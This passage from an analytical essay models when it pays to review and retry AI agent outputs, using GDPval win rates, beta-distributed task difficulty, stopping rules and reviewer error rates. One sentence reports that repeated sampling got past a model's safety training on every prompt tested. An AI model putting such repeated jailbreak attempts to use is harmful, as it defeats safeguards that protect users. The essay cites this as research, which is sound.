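Reading every attempt is right when the reviewer can judge quality only by comparison. Many people can tell which of two slide decks is better but not how good either is. Patwardhan and colleagues had their experts rank deliverables for a similar reason, since structure, style and relevance counted as well as correctness. Side-by-side reading also helps if it makes review much faster, for instance because a disagreement between two attempts shows where one of them must be wrong. In the example, side-by-side reading would have to take less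 than 22 minutes per attempt to beat reading four in turn at 40 minutes each. If the result is urgent and four reviewers are free, they can each read one attempt and finish in 40 minutes, though this takes 160 minutes of work in total.

### GDPval's results for 2025 models

Patwardhan and colleagues applied the same formula to professional work, with H at 404 minutes and R at 109. They used the model's win rate against a human expert as its success rate. In their "try once" case, the expert reviews one output and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. In their "try n times" case, the expert asks for new outputs before giving up. The published figures for this second case are for unlimited retries.

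The models are outdated, but their results fall on both sides of the break-even rate. A figure below 1 means that using the model made the work slower or more expensive.

| Model | Win rate | Speed, no review | Speed, try once | Speed, unlimited retries | Cost saving, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
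| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.63× |

Based on the run times implied by the table, the break-even success rate is about 27 to 28%. GPT-4o's was 12.5%. Each of its outputs took 110 minutes to produce and review, but saved an average of only about 50 of the 404 minutes the task takes by hand. An expert who tried it once therefore lost 60 minutes on average. An expert who kept trying until an output succeeded would have reviewed eight outputs and spent 882 minutes on average.

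An attempt by GPT-5 took slightly longer, 113 minutes including the review, but saved an average of 158 minutes. An expert needed an average of 2.6 attempts, or 291 minutes, to get an acceptable output. Retries therefore made GPT-5 more useful and GPT-4o less useful, though the review took the same time for both. Most of GPT-5's benefit came from the first three attempts. By the same formula, an expert who stopped after three would have worked 1.28 times faster, compared with 1.39 times for one who kept retrying until an output was acceptable.

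The break-even win rate was lower for money, at about 24%, because the average review cost $86 and doing the average task by hand cost $361. A model with a 26% win rate would have saved money but taken more time.

### What the GDPval calculation assumes

The calculation gives every task the same success rate and assumes each retry has an independent chance of success at that rate. Patwardhan and colleagues write their formula for a single task but fill in averages over all 220. Using averages doesn't distort the result for one try, as long as the model's success is unrelated to the length of the task, but it can reverse the result for unlimited retries. If GPT-5 had succeeded 68% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the other half, its average would still have been 39%. But an expert who always retried until success would have needed 167 minutes for each easier task and 1,135 for each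 harder one. The average would be 651 minutes, which is slower than working by hand, whereas the published figure is faster.

The security benchmark described earlier showed this kind of split between tasks, and so does SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt but only 68.7% within four, so the model failed nearly a third of them four times in a row.

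GPT-5 and the other models won most often on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. Their successes therefore saved less time than the 404-minute average, so the speeds in the table are probably somewhat too high.

The expert's verdict is also uncertain, although the calculation treats it as final. GDPval's graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so one expert could pass an output that another would fail.

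Some of the omissions understate how much time the models save. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional who has seen one failure can improve the instructions, which should raise the chance of success on the next try. They also leave out any review of the human expert's work, though someone would often check that too. If that check also took 109 minutes, the time for doing the task by hand would rise from 404 to 513 minutes, and the speedup from trying GPT-5 once would rise from 1.12 to 1.20 times.

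Finally, a rejected output may contain a usable table or a good outline, and the reviewer has already read the source documents, but the calculation assumes that the expert starts from nothing after a failure. Suppose that in the running example, reviewing one failed attempt cuts the remaining manual work from 240 minutes to 180. The first review is then worthwhile even if the agent never succeeds, because it takes 40 minutes and saves 60. The case for further attempts is weaker, because a success on the second would save only the remaining 180 minutes of manual work, which raises the break-even rate from 17% to 22%.

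### The same calculation with newer win rates

The most recent published win-or-tie rates against human experts date from April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table below uses these rates in the GDPval formula, keeping the original 109-minute review and GPT-5's run time of four and a half minutes.

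| Model | Rate used as p | Speed, try once | Speed, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, clear wins only | 49.8% | 1.28× | 1.77× |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, wins or ties | 70.9% | 1.75× | 2.52× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, wins or ties | 67.3% | 1.64× | 2.40× |
| Claude Opus 4.7, wins or ties | 80.3% | 2.09× | 2.86× |
| GPT-5.4, wins or ties | 83.0% | 2.22× | 2.95× |
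| GPT-5.5, wins or ties | 84.9% | 2.32× | 3.02× |

All of these rates are far above break-even, so for work like GDPval's, a first attempt is now clearly worth reviewing. The value of retries has also changed. With GPT-5.5, one try cuts the average time per task from 404 minutes to 174, a second cuts it to 140, and unlimited retries cut it only to 134. Even the estimate that a second try saves 34 minutes assumes that a task GPT-5.5 has just failed is no harder than the rest.

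The two rows for GPT-5.2 show how much the result depends on whether ties count as wins. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports the rates with and without ties, which differ by 21 percentage points. For GPT-5 the difference was only about three points (38.8% wins or ties, 35.5% clear wins), so the 39.0% in the original calculation appears to include ties. Counting ties is reasonable if the alternative is a human's version that the expert would have liked equally well.

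A more lenient standard would also change the 2025 results. When experts re-rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", which implies that roughly 18% of all GPT-5 outputs were unfit for use. If a reviewer accepted anything usable, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82%, and one try would have made the work 2.2 times faster. A team therefore has to decide what it would accept before it can use a published win rate in the formula.

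Newer models may also take longer to run. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Thinking completed GDPval tasks more than 11 times as fast as experts, so its runs could have taken up to 37 minutes. If GPT-5.5 needed 37 minutes and the expert waited for it, the gain from one try would fall from 2.32 to 1.95 times. The 109-minute review time is even older and comes from graders judging 2025 models. Nobody has published a new measurement for outputs that are longer, better or wrong in less obvious ways.

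Releases since April don't provide a newer success rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports Elo ratings from a version of GDPval that compares models with each other instead of with human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 implies that graders would prefer its output about 81% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs this version, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models are therefore probably above 84.9% against human experts, but Elo ratings don't show by how much, so they can't supply the success rate required by the break-even rule.

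GDPval's tasks also come with complete instructions, and harder work can still fall below break-even. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November that covers fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12%. If a professional would accept 12% of attempts, a review would be worthwhile only if it took less than about an eighth of the time needed to do the task by hand. For a design that takes 100 hours by hand, a ten-hour review of the agent's attempt would be worthwhile, but a 20-hour review would not.

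## When to stop after repeated rejections

To apply the break-even rate R/H, a reviewer needs to know the chance that the next attempt will succeed. So far we have assumed that this chance stays at 40% however many attempts fail. On a real task it falls with each failure, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance whether the task suits the agent, and a failure is evidence that it doesn't.

Suppose that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 40%. Of 100 tasks, 40 succeed at the first attempt and 60 fail. Those 60 consist of 50 impossible tasks and 10 that were unlucky, so a second attempt at one of them succeeds about 13% of the time. That is below the example's break-even rate of one in six, and the reviewer should do the task by hand after a single failure. (The reviewer still makes no mistakes here, so every rejected attempt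 is a real failure.)

### The beta distribution and the stopping rule

Most agents' tasks don't fall into two such groups. Their success rates spread over the whole range from zero to one, and statisticians often describe a spread like this with a *beta distribution*. This is a family of curves whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The share of tasks with a success rate close to p is proportional to

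p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

The average success rate is α/(α + β). The larger α + β is, the more closely the tasks' success rates cluster around that average.

Two agents with the same average success rate of 40% can be very different to work with. If an agent's success rates across tasks follow Beta(0.4, 0.6), about 30% of tasks have a rate below 10% and 13% have one above 90%. If they follow Beta(4, 6), about four-fifths of tasks have a rate between 20% and 60%, and fewer than 1% have one below 10%.

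Now suppose that k attempts at one task have all failed. A task with success rate p had a probability of (1 − p)^k of producing that result. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, therefore multiplies the original curve by (1 − p)^k. The product is another beta curve, with β + k in place of β, and its average is the chance that the next attempt succeeds:

α/(α + β + k).

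The reviewer should stop once this falls below R/H.

| Failures so far (k) | Next attempt succeeds, Beta(0.4, 0.6) | Next attempt succeeds, Beta(4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 36% |
| 2 | 13% | 33% |
| 5 | 7% | 27% |
| 10 | 4% | 20% |
| 13 | 3% | 17.4% |
| 14 | 3% | 16.7% |

With the first agent, the chance of success after two failures is below 16.7%, so the reviewer should read at most two attempts. With the second, it stays above 16.7% until the fourteenth failure, so fourteen reviews are justified and a fifteenth would exactly break even.

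The limit also depends on how long the task takes by hand. If it takes 480 minutes instead of 240, the break-even rate halves and it is worth checking four attempts from the first agent instead of two.

The next table shows the average total time under different limits, including the manual work when every attempt fails.

| Most attempts reviewed | Average time, Beta(0.4, 0.6) | Average time, Beta(4, 6) |
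|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 1 | 184 minutes | 184 minutes |
| 2 | 179 minutes | 156 minutes |
| 3 | 183 minutes | 140 minutes |
| 5 | 197 minutes | 127 minutes |
| 14 | 272 minutes | 119 minutes |
| No limit | infinite | 120 minutes |

A reviewer who wrongly treats the first agent like the second and reads up to fourteen attempts spends 272 minutes on average, longer than doing every task by hand would take. The opposite mistake, giving up on the second agent after two attempts, adds only 37 minutes. A team that doesn't know which kind of agent it has can set a limit of three attempts, which takes at most 4 minutes longer than the best limit for the first agent and 21 minutes longer for the second.

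The infinite entry arises because, when α is 1 or less, so many tasks have a success rate near zero that the average number of attempts needed for a success is infinite. A few of these tasks would take up all of the reviewer's time.

### Why looking one review ahead is enough

The rule compares stopping with reviewing just one more attempt, and looking further ahead wouldn't change the decision. Each failure lowers the chance of success, so once the next review loses time on average, every later one would lose more. If the next review gains time on average, doing it and then stopping is already better than stopping now. Looking only one step ahead can be a mistake in some other problems, where a step that loses time by itself makes later gains possible.

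Mathematicians call such a problem *monotone*, meaning that once stopping is better than taking exactly one more step, it stays better. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that looking one step ahead is the best policy for a monotone problem with a limited number of steps, and also for one without a limit if some further conditions hold.

The argument fails if later reviews take much less time than the first. Suppose the task takes 240 minutes by hand, and the reviewer needs 120 minutes to check the first attempt, mostly to learn the source material, but only 20 minutes for each one after that. If the success rate is known to be 40%, the first review saves an average of 96 minutes of work by hand but takes 120, so a reviewer looking only one step ahead would never start. But a reviewer who continues until an attempt succeeds needs only 150 minutes on average.

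The formula also fails if the reviewer improves the instructions after a failure, because earlier failures are then weaker evidence about the next attempt. Three failures caused by the same misunderstanding are stronger evidence against making a fourth attempt than three unrelated mistakes, although k = 3 in both cases.

### Finding out how much tasks differ

A pilot needs at least two attempts per task to distinguish the two agents, because both would succeed on about 40% of tasks with a single attempt. With two attempts per task, the first agent would succeed exactly once on about 12 of 50 tasks, and the second on about 22.

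The pilot's correlation between attempts at the same task, ρ, gives α + β directly, because for a beta distribution α + β = 1/ρ − 1. It also gives a shortcut for the second attempt. If the average success rate is p, the chance of success after one failure is

p(1 − ρ),

and this holds for any distribution of difficulty, not only the beta. With p = 0.4 and a break-even rate of one in six, a second review is worthwhile only if ρ is below about 0.58.

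With more data, a team can fit α and β to the number of successes on each task. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, choose the values that make the observed counts most probable. Their method works even when tasks have had different numbers of attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, fits difficulty in the same way from a pilot, typically of 8 to 64 samples per task. Iyengar's method can also add a separate group for tasks that the agent never solves, because a beta curve alone gives every task some chance of success.

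A coding agent's attempts at the same task have a very strong tendency to succeed or fail together. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs from four pairings of model and agent program on real software issues, with success judged by automated tests. The correlation between attempts at the same issue ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For an agent that succeeds 40% of the time on average, a correlation that high would cut the chance of success after one failure to between 7% and 11%. The reviewer in the running example should therefore read one attempt and, if it fails, do the task by hand.

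If GPT-5.5's results on GDPval clustered as strongly as those of the coding agents, a second try would succeed only 16% to 24% of the time, rather than 84.9%. That is below GDPval's break-even rate of about 28%, so the second review would lose time. Coding issues graded by tests may cluster more than office work graded by experts, because an agent will fail every time if the tests require something the issue's description doesn't mention. A team should therefore measure the correlation ρ on its own tasks.

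Srinivasan and colleagues also used the success rate in half of a task's attempts to predict the outcomes of the other half. When they compared random successes with random failures from the whole collection, the prediction ranked the success higher 97% of the time. The agent's early steps, by contrast, didn't help to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, even a language model trained to do this did no better than chance. In 216 of the 224 configurations tested, abandoning unpromising runs and starting again solved fewer issues and used more tokens than letting every run finish.

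Switching to a different agent after a failure may help less than it seems, because agents tend to struggle with the same tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues compared two agent programs that used the same model on 7,102 issues. One solved 47% on average and the other 33%, but issues that were harder for one were mostly harder for the other (rank correlation 0.67). Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of two different models on mathematics problems.

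### Why coverage grows so slowly

Differences in difficulty between tasks also slow the growth of coverage. Iyengar examined samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Its average success rate was 27% per try. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%, of them. Using the success rate measured for each problem, the expected figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

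A beta distribution with α of about 0.32 and β of about 0.88 reproduces both the 27% and the 61%. It also stays close to this model's measured coverage well beyond ten tries, predicting 81% with 100 samples (82.9% measured) and 96% with 10,000 (98.44% measured). Under this distribution, the chance of success falls from 27% on the first attempt to 15% on the second if the first fails, so a reviewer who needs at least a one-in-six chance of success to break even should stop after one failure.

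In 2024 Brown and colleagues found that such slow growth follows a regular pattern. With n samples per problem, coverage was close to

exp(−c × n^(−b)),

where c and b are positive constants for each model and benchmark. As coverage approaches 100%, the share of unsolved problems is roughly c × n^(−b), which is a *power law*: every tenfold increase in n divides it by the same factor. The gains could be large over a wide enough range. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from solving 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample to 57% with 10,000. The formula didn't fit everywhere. It was a poor match for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs, for example, and the Pythia models solved no programming-contest problems at all, even with 10,000 samples.

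The power law was puzzling because the chance that all n attempts at a single problem fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the two patterns are compatible. They confirmed from the recorded samples that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. But after many attempts, nearly all the unsolved problems are very hard, so the average failure rate depends on how many very hard problems there are. They proved that this average follows a power law with exponent b if the number of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it is. A beta distribution has this shape, with b equal to α. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a power law from beta-distributed difficulty.

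Schaeffer and colleagues could also explain why one model was an exception. In tests of how often repeated attempts get past a model's safety training, its resistance fell faster than any power law. Attackers had succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the average decline.

Extra attempts help little on the hardest tasks, and the smaller the exponent α, the less they help. With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts eventually divides the share of unsolved tasks by 2.5. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, estimate an exponent of only 0.12 for a coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues. With that exponent, ten times as many attempts solve only about a quarter of the issues still open.

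Researchers disagree about how to forecast coverage from a small pilot. Kazdan and colleagues criticise the usual method, which fits a straight line to the early results on logarithmic axes. They object that the points aren't independent because they come from the same samples, that some points are much more precise than others, and that the power law may apply only at more attempts than the pilot contains. In their tests, fitting a beta distribution gave better forecasts. Iyengar, using a similar fit, found no advantage over power-law forecasts for coverage alone. The dispute concerns hundreds or thousands of attempts. A reviewer who can read only a few mainly needs to know how much the first one or two failures lower the chance of success, which a small pilot can measure directly.

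### When attempts differ in quality

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves the general problem of when to stop looking for something better. In its model, a searcher faces closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. The searcher gives something up to open each box and keeps only the best reward found. Here, each box is an agent's attempt, opening it means spending R minutes on a review, and the reward v is the attempt's value in minutes of work.

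Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation price*, z. This is the value at which the searcher doesn't mind whether they keep what they have or open one more box. It satisfies

average of max(v − z, 0) = R.

The left side is the average improvement from one more attempt for someone who already has one worth z. If all attempts come from the same distribution, the best policy is to stop at the first one worth more than z. This equation gives the 400-minute threshold in the earlier example of attempts with varying quality.

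For a smaller example, suppose that 60% of attempts are wrong and worth nothing, 20% are usable and save 240 minutes of manual work, and 20% are polished enough to also save 240 minutes of later editing, for a total of 480. If a review takes 40 minutes, the equation becomes 0.2 × (480 − z) = 40, and z is 280 minutes. A reviewer who finds a usable attempt should keep it and review another, because the next one has a 20% chance of saving 240 more minutes, an average gain of 48 minutes for 40 minutes of review. If a review took 50 minutes, z would fall to 235, and the reviewer should accept the first usable attempt.

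When an attempt is either right or wrong, the equation gives z = H − R/p, which is 140 minutes in the running example. z is positive exactly when p is greater than R/H, so the break-even rule is a special case of Weitzman's rule.

Weitzman also showed that when boxes differ, the best one to open first is the one with the highest reservation price, even if another has a higher average reward. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) simplifies an example from Weitzman's paper. Box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. A has the higher average reward, 77.5 against 48, but its reservation price is 70 and B's is 140. Opening B first, and A only if B is empty, yields an average of 78 after costs. Opening A first yields at most 75 on average, because B is still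 worth opening even if A contains 100. For the same reason, someone with two agents may do best to try the erratic one first and keep the steady one in reserve.

These results assume that the searcher knows the distribution of rewards and that one box reveals nothing about the others. Weitzman notes that the model leaves out learning during the search. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) presents a method that learns the threshold during the search. A language model writes answers one at a time, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores each one. After a minimum number of answers, the method fits a curve to the upper half of the scores and deliberately makes an optimistic estimate of z to avoid stopping too soon. It stops once the best answer exceeds that estimate. Because scores for different questions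 aren't comparable, the method first converts each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the answer.

Kalayci and colleagues tested this adaptive method on 200 prompts with four small models and two reward models, using 960 stored answers for each combination. To reach the same average quality, it needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than producing a fixed number and keeping the best. The reduction was largest when the quality target was strict.

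These savings are in machine output, which a reward model scores almost instantly. A person who needs 40 minutes per review couldn't learn a threshold this way, since six reviews would take as long as the task. The reviewer would need to take the distribution of quality from earlier tasks. Even for machines, producing answers one at a time adds delay. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) proposes at most two batches instead, with the second less likely if the first was slow. In simulations, this matched the quality of a fixed number of answers with less computing and delay combined.

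### Moving on to another task

A reviewer with a queue of tasks can also set a failed task aside and check an attempt at another one, instead of retrying the failed task or doing it by hand. If success rates across tasks follow a Beta(0.4, 0.6) distribution, a second attempt at a failed task succeeds 20% of the time, compared with 40% for a first attempt at a new task.

Meir and colleagues turned this into a policy called *reset-and-discard*. The agent attempts each task in the queue once before retrying any. Solved tasks leave the queue, and failed ones go to the back. They proved that when the number of attempts is limited and tasks vary in difficulty, this policy solves more tasks on average than any policy that attempts the same task several times in a row. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the difficulty distribution.

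A test of this result used stored runs, including 250 runs by a 2024 coding agent on each of 266 issues from SWE-bench Lite. It compared reset-and-discard, which moves on to other issues, with a policy that stayed with each issue until the agent solved it. To solve 5% of the issues, reset-and-discard needed 95 attempts and the comparison policy needed 3,340. To solve 25%, reset-and-discard needed 922 and the comparison policy needed 16,165. Across all the targets, the comparison policy needed 17 to 36 times as many attempts.

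The ratios are so large because the comparison policy has no limit on attempts per issue, so a few nearly impossible issues take up most of its attempts. No human reviewer would keep going that long. The gain is much smaller when compared with the two-review limit from the start of this section. With time for 30 reviews and plenty of tasks waiting, a reviewer who reads one attempt per task finishes 12 tasks on average, and one who reads up to two attempts per task finishes about 10.

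Moving on keeps its advantage even if the reviewer makes some errors. The proof requires only that the false rejection and false acceptance rates add up to less than 100%, so that the reviewer accepts correct work more often than wrong work. In the running example, they add up to 30%. But Meir and colleagues count only the correct work that the reviewer accepts and don't penalize accepted wrong work. In a simulation on school mathematics problems with an average of one attempt per problem, moving on solved 81% of the problems and persisting solved 34% when the checker was perfect. When the checker accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones, the figures were 77% and 68%. Persisting improved because false acceptances ended many hopeless searches early, but each false acceptance also left a wrong answer in the accepted work.

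Moving on to another task helps only if the reviewer can leave some tasks unfinished or wants as many as possible finished early. If every task must eventually be finished and the reviewer applies the same stopping rule to each, the order of the tasks doesn't change the total time.

The proof also assumes that every attempt takes the same time to review, but a second attempt at the same task may be quicker. With Beta(0.4, 0.6), the second attempt is half as likely to succeed as a first attempt at a new task, so staying with the task is worthwhile only if the second review takes less than 20 minutes instead of the usual 40. With Beta(4, 6), the second review needs to take less than about 36 minutes.

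## What reviewer errors do to accepted work

The stopping rules so far assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake. With the reviewer in the running example, 25% of accepted work is wrong, and making more agent attempts doesn't lower that share.

### Why more attempts don't raise precision

The probability that an attempt is correct and the reviewer accepts it is pa. The probability that it is wrong and the reviewer accepts it anyway is (1 − p)b. The chance that the reviewer accepts any given attempt is the sum of the two,

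s = pa + (1 − p)b,

which is 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 in the example. The precision of acceptance is the correct part of this sum divided by the whole:

precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75%.

Suppose the reviewer checks up to n attempts and keeps the first one they accept. To finish with a correct attempt at review k, they must reject the k − 1 attempts before it, with probability (1 − s)^(k−1), and then accept a correct one, with probability pa. Adding this up over n reviews gives

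chance of finishing with correct work = (pa/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The chance of finishing with wrong work is the same expression with (1 − p)b in place of pa. Both chances grow with n by the same factor, so their ratio stays at three to one.

| Attempts allowed (n) | Coverage | Finishes with correct work | Finishes with wrong work | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 12% | 52% |
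| 2 | 64% | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| 4 | 87% | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| 8 | 98% | 75% | 25% | 1% |

Iyengar derives the same formula for a checker that looks at all n attempts and submits an accepted one at random, and calls pa/s the "precision ceiling". With eight attempts, at least one is correct 98% of the time, but the reviewer ends up with correct work only 75% of the time. The ceiling hardly matters over a few attempts if b is very small, because Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the chance of finishing with correct work by at most nb. For four attempts, that is at most four percentage points when b is 1%.

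Before review, the odds that an attempt is correct are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. Acceptance multiplies these odds by a/b, the reviewer's acceptance rate for correct work divided by the rate for wrong work. Here a/b is 4.5, so the odds become 3 to 1, which is a precision of 75%. A precision of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so a/b would have to be 28.5. A reviewer who still accepted 90% of correct work could then accept only about 3% of wrong work. A more reliable agent would raise the ceiling on precision by improving the odds before review, and a better reviewer would raise it by increasing a/b, but more attempts would change neither.

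### Acceptances after several rejections

Precision stays at 75% on every attempt only if all tasks are equally hard. The agent in the earlier example succeeds 80% of the time on half its tasks and never on the other half. Of its 100 first attempts, the reviewer accepts 36 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, as before. Only 12 of the 52 remaining tasks come from the half that the agent can do. On the second attempt at the remaining tasks, the reviewer accepts about 8.6 correct attempts and 8.5 wrong ones, so precision falls to 50%. It falls to 24% on the third.

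The reviewer still accepts 20% of wrong attempts, but nearly all the attempts they now see are wrong. If they continued until they had accepted an attempt for every task, all 50 impossible tasks would end in a wrong acceptance, and 53% of the accepted work would be wrong.

The fall is slower when difficulty varies more smoothly. The table compares this agent with the two beta-distributed agents from the previous section, all with an average success rate of 40%.

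| Review at which the reviewer accepts | Precision, half at 80% and half at 0% | Precision, Beta(0.4, 0.6) | Precision, Beta(4, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 73% |
| 3 | 24% | 46% | 70% |
| 4 | 9% | 37% | 68% |

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect with an automatic checker. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem in a set. The checker accepted a solution if its final answer matched the reference answer. The researchers then grouped the problems by how long the first acceptance took. Three mathematics PhDs re-marked 100 randomly chosen accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from.

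| First acceptance | Accepted solutions that the mathematicians judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Within 2 attempts | 28% |
| At attempt 3 or 4 | 35% |
| At attempts 5 to 8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the 95% intervals for the share of wrong work are 20% to 38% among the early acceptances and 39% to 59% among the latest, so the rise is real, although the middle group's share could be close to either. Two AI judges found the same pattern but at most about half as many errors. The first group leaves out problems on which the checker accepted both of the first two solutions. Those problems are probably the easiest, so the share of wrong work among all early acceptances may be below 28%.

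The checker checks only the final answer, so a wrong solution can pass if faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Rao and colleagues call these lucky guesses. A person who reads the reasoning should catch many of them, so the percentages don't apply to human review, but the cause of the rise still does because it depends only on how tasks differ.

In their proof, expected precision falls with every rejection before the acceptance because each rejection makes a low success rate on the task more likely, and precision is lower when the success rate is lower. They start from a uniform spread of success rates, but the argument works for any spread, provided the reviewer accepts correct work more often than wrong work. With a uniform spread, precision approaches zero as rejections accumulate. If the agent had at least a 10% chance of success on every task, precision with the running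 example's reviewer would never fall below 33%.

The proof also assumes that b is the same for every task, which may be too pessimistic. Iyengar found that an AI checker of code patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. If human reviewers do the same, they accept wrong work less often on the hard tasks where late acceptances come from, and precision falls more slowly than in the table.

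In another experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0" and measured how often a different small model produced a solution matching the false reference. It did so in 4.3% of cases with two attempts per problem and 28.1% with sixteen. More attempts give an agent more chances to produce a wrong answer that a flawed check accepts.

### Including the cost of a wrong acceptance

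As before, L is net of the manual work saved by accepting the attempt. If a defect surfaces after a week and takes 600 minutes to fix, including redoing the task, L is 600 − 240 = 360 minutes. If a colleague can fix it in ten minutes, L is negative, and accepting the attempt was a good decision despite the error.

One more review takes R minutes. With probability pa, it saves H, and with probability (1 − p)b, it costs L. Leaving out the small cost of the run, the review pays when

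paH > (1 − p)bL + R.

In the example, the left side is 86.4 minutes and the right side is 0.12 × L + 40. A review therefore pays only if L is below about 387 minutes. Rearranging the condition gives the lowest success rate at which a review is worthwhile:

p > (R + bL) / (aH + bL).

For a reviewer who makes no mistakes, this reduces to the earlier rule that p must exceed R/H. With the example's error rates, the break-even rate is 18.5% if L is zero, 33% if L is 240 minutes, and 75% if L is 2,400 minutes (a working week).

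Rare disasters can make the agent not worth using. If 19 out of 20 wrong acceptances cause no net loss of time and the other wastes 8,000 minutes, L averages 400 minutes, and the reviewer in the example should do every task by hand.

As with a perfect reviewer, if all attempts are equally likely to succeed, each further review has the same average gain or loss as the first. The next table shows the average total time, including later losses.

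| L | Up to 1 review | Up to 3 reviews | Until acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 194 minutes | 157 minutes | 143 minutes |
| 240 minutes | 222 minutes | 208 minutes | 203 minutes |
| 387 minutes | 240 minutes | 240 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 600 minutes | 266 minutes | 286 minutes | 293 minutes |

If all attempts are alike, the reviewer should either keep checking until they accept one or not start at all. A limit such as three attempts is the best policy only when tasks differ, as in the previous section. The table below applies that section's stopping rule with the new break-even rates.

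| L | Break-even success rate | Most reviews worth doing, Beta(0.4, 0.6) | Most reviews worth doing, Beta(4, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 18.5% | 2 | 14 |
| 120 minutes | 26.7% | 1 | 7 |
| 240 minutes | 33.3% | 1 | 3 |
| 360 minutes | 38.9% | 1 | 1 |
| 600 minutes | 47.6% | 0 | 0 |

When L is zero, the limits are the same as for a reviewer who makes no mistakes. Errors make each review less valuable, but they also make each rejection weaker evidence against the task, because the rejected attempt may have been correct. The two effects roughly cancel out. Later losses shorten the search much more. An L of four hours reduces the limit for the Beta(4, 6) agent from fourteen reviews to three.

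### A stricter standard

Reviewers can accept less wrong work without getting better at finding faults if they reject more of the attempts they doubt, but they will also reject more correct work. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of correct work accepted against the share of wrong work accepted as the standard moves from strict to lenient. A more skilled reviewer has a higher curve, and choosing a standard means choosing a point on it.

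The earlier model of rare errors provides such a curve. It has one bell curve of evidence for correct attempts and another for wrong ones. In the table below, the reviewer keeps the same skill and 40-minute review but rejects on progressively weaker evidence. Each step is one standard deviation, and times include later losses.

| Standard | a | b | Precision | Reviews per accepted attempt | Time with one review, L = 240 | Time until acceptance, L = 240 | Time until acceptance, L = 600 |
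|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 90% | 20% | 75% | 2.1 | 222 min | 203 min | 293 min |
| Half a step stricter | 78% | 9% | 85% | 2.7 | 218 min | 180 min | 232 min |
| One step stricter | 61% | 3% | 93% | 3.8 | 226 min | 187 min | 214 min |
| One and a half steps stricter | 41% | 1% | 97% | 5.8 | 242 min | 250 min | 262 min |

Resampling makes a stricter standard practical because a reviewer who wrongly rejects a correct attempt can review further attempts instead of doing 240 minutes of manual work. With L at 240 minutes, the standard one step stricter is worse than the original when there is only one attempt (226 minutes against 222), but better when the reviewer can keep going until an attempt is accepted (187 against 203).

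A stricter standard can also make an agent worth using. With L at 600 minutes, the original reviewer should do the task by hand, which takes 240 minutes, because using the agent takes 293 on average. If the same reviewer's standard is one step stricter, using the agent takes 214 minutes on average.

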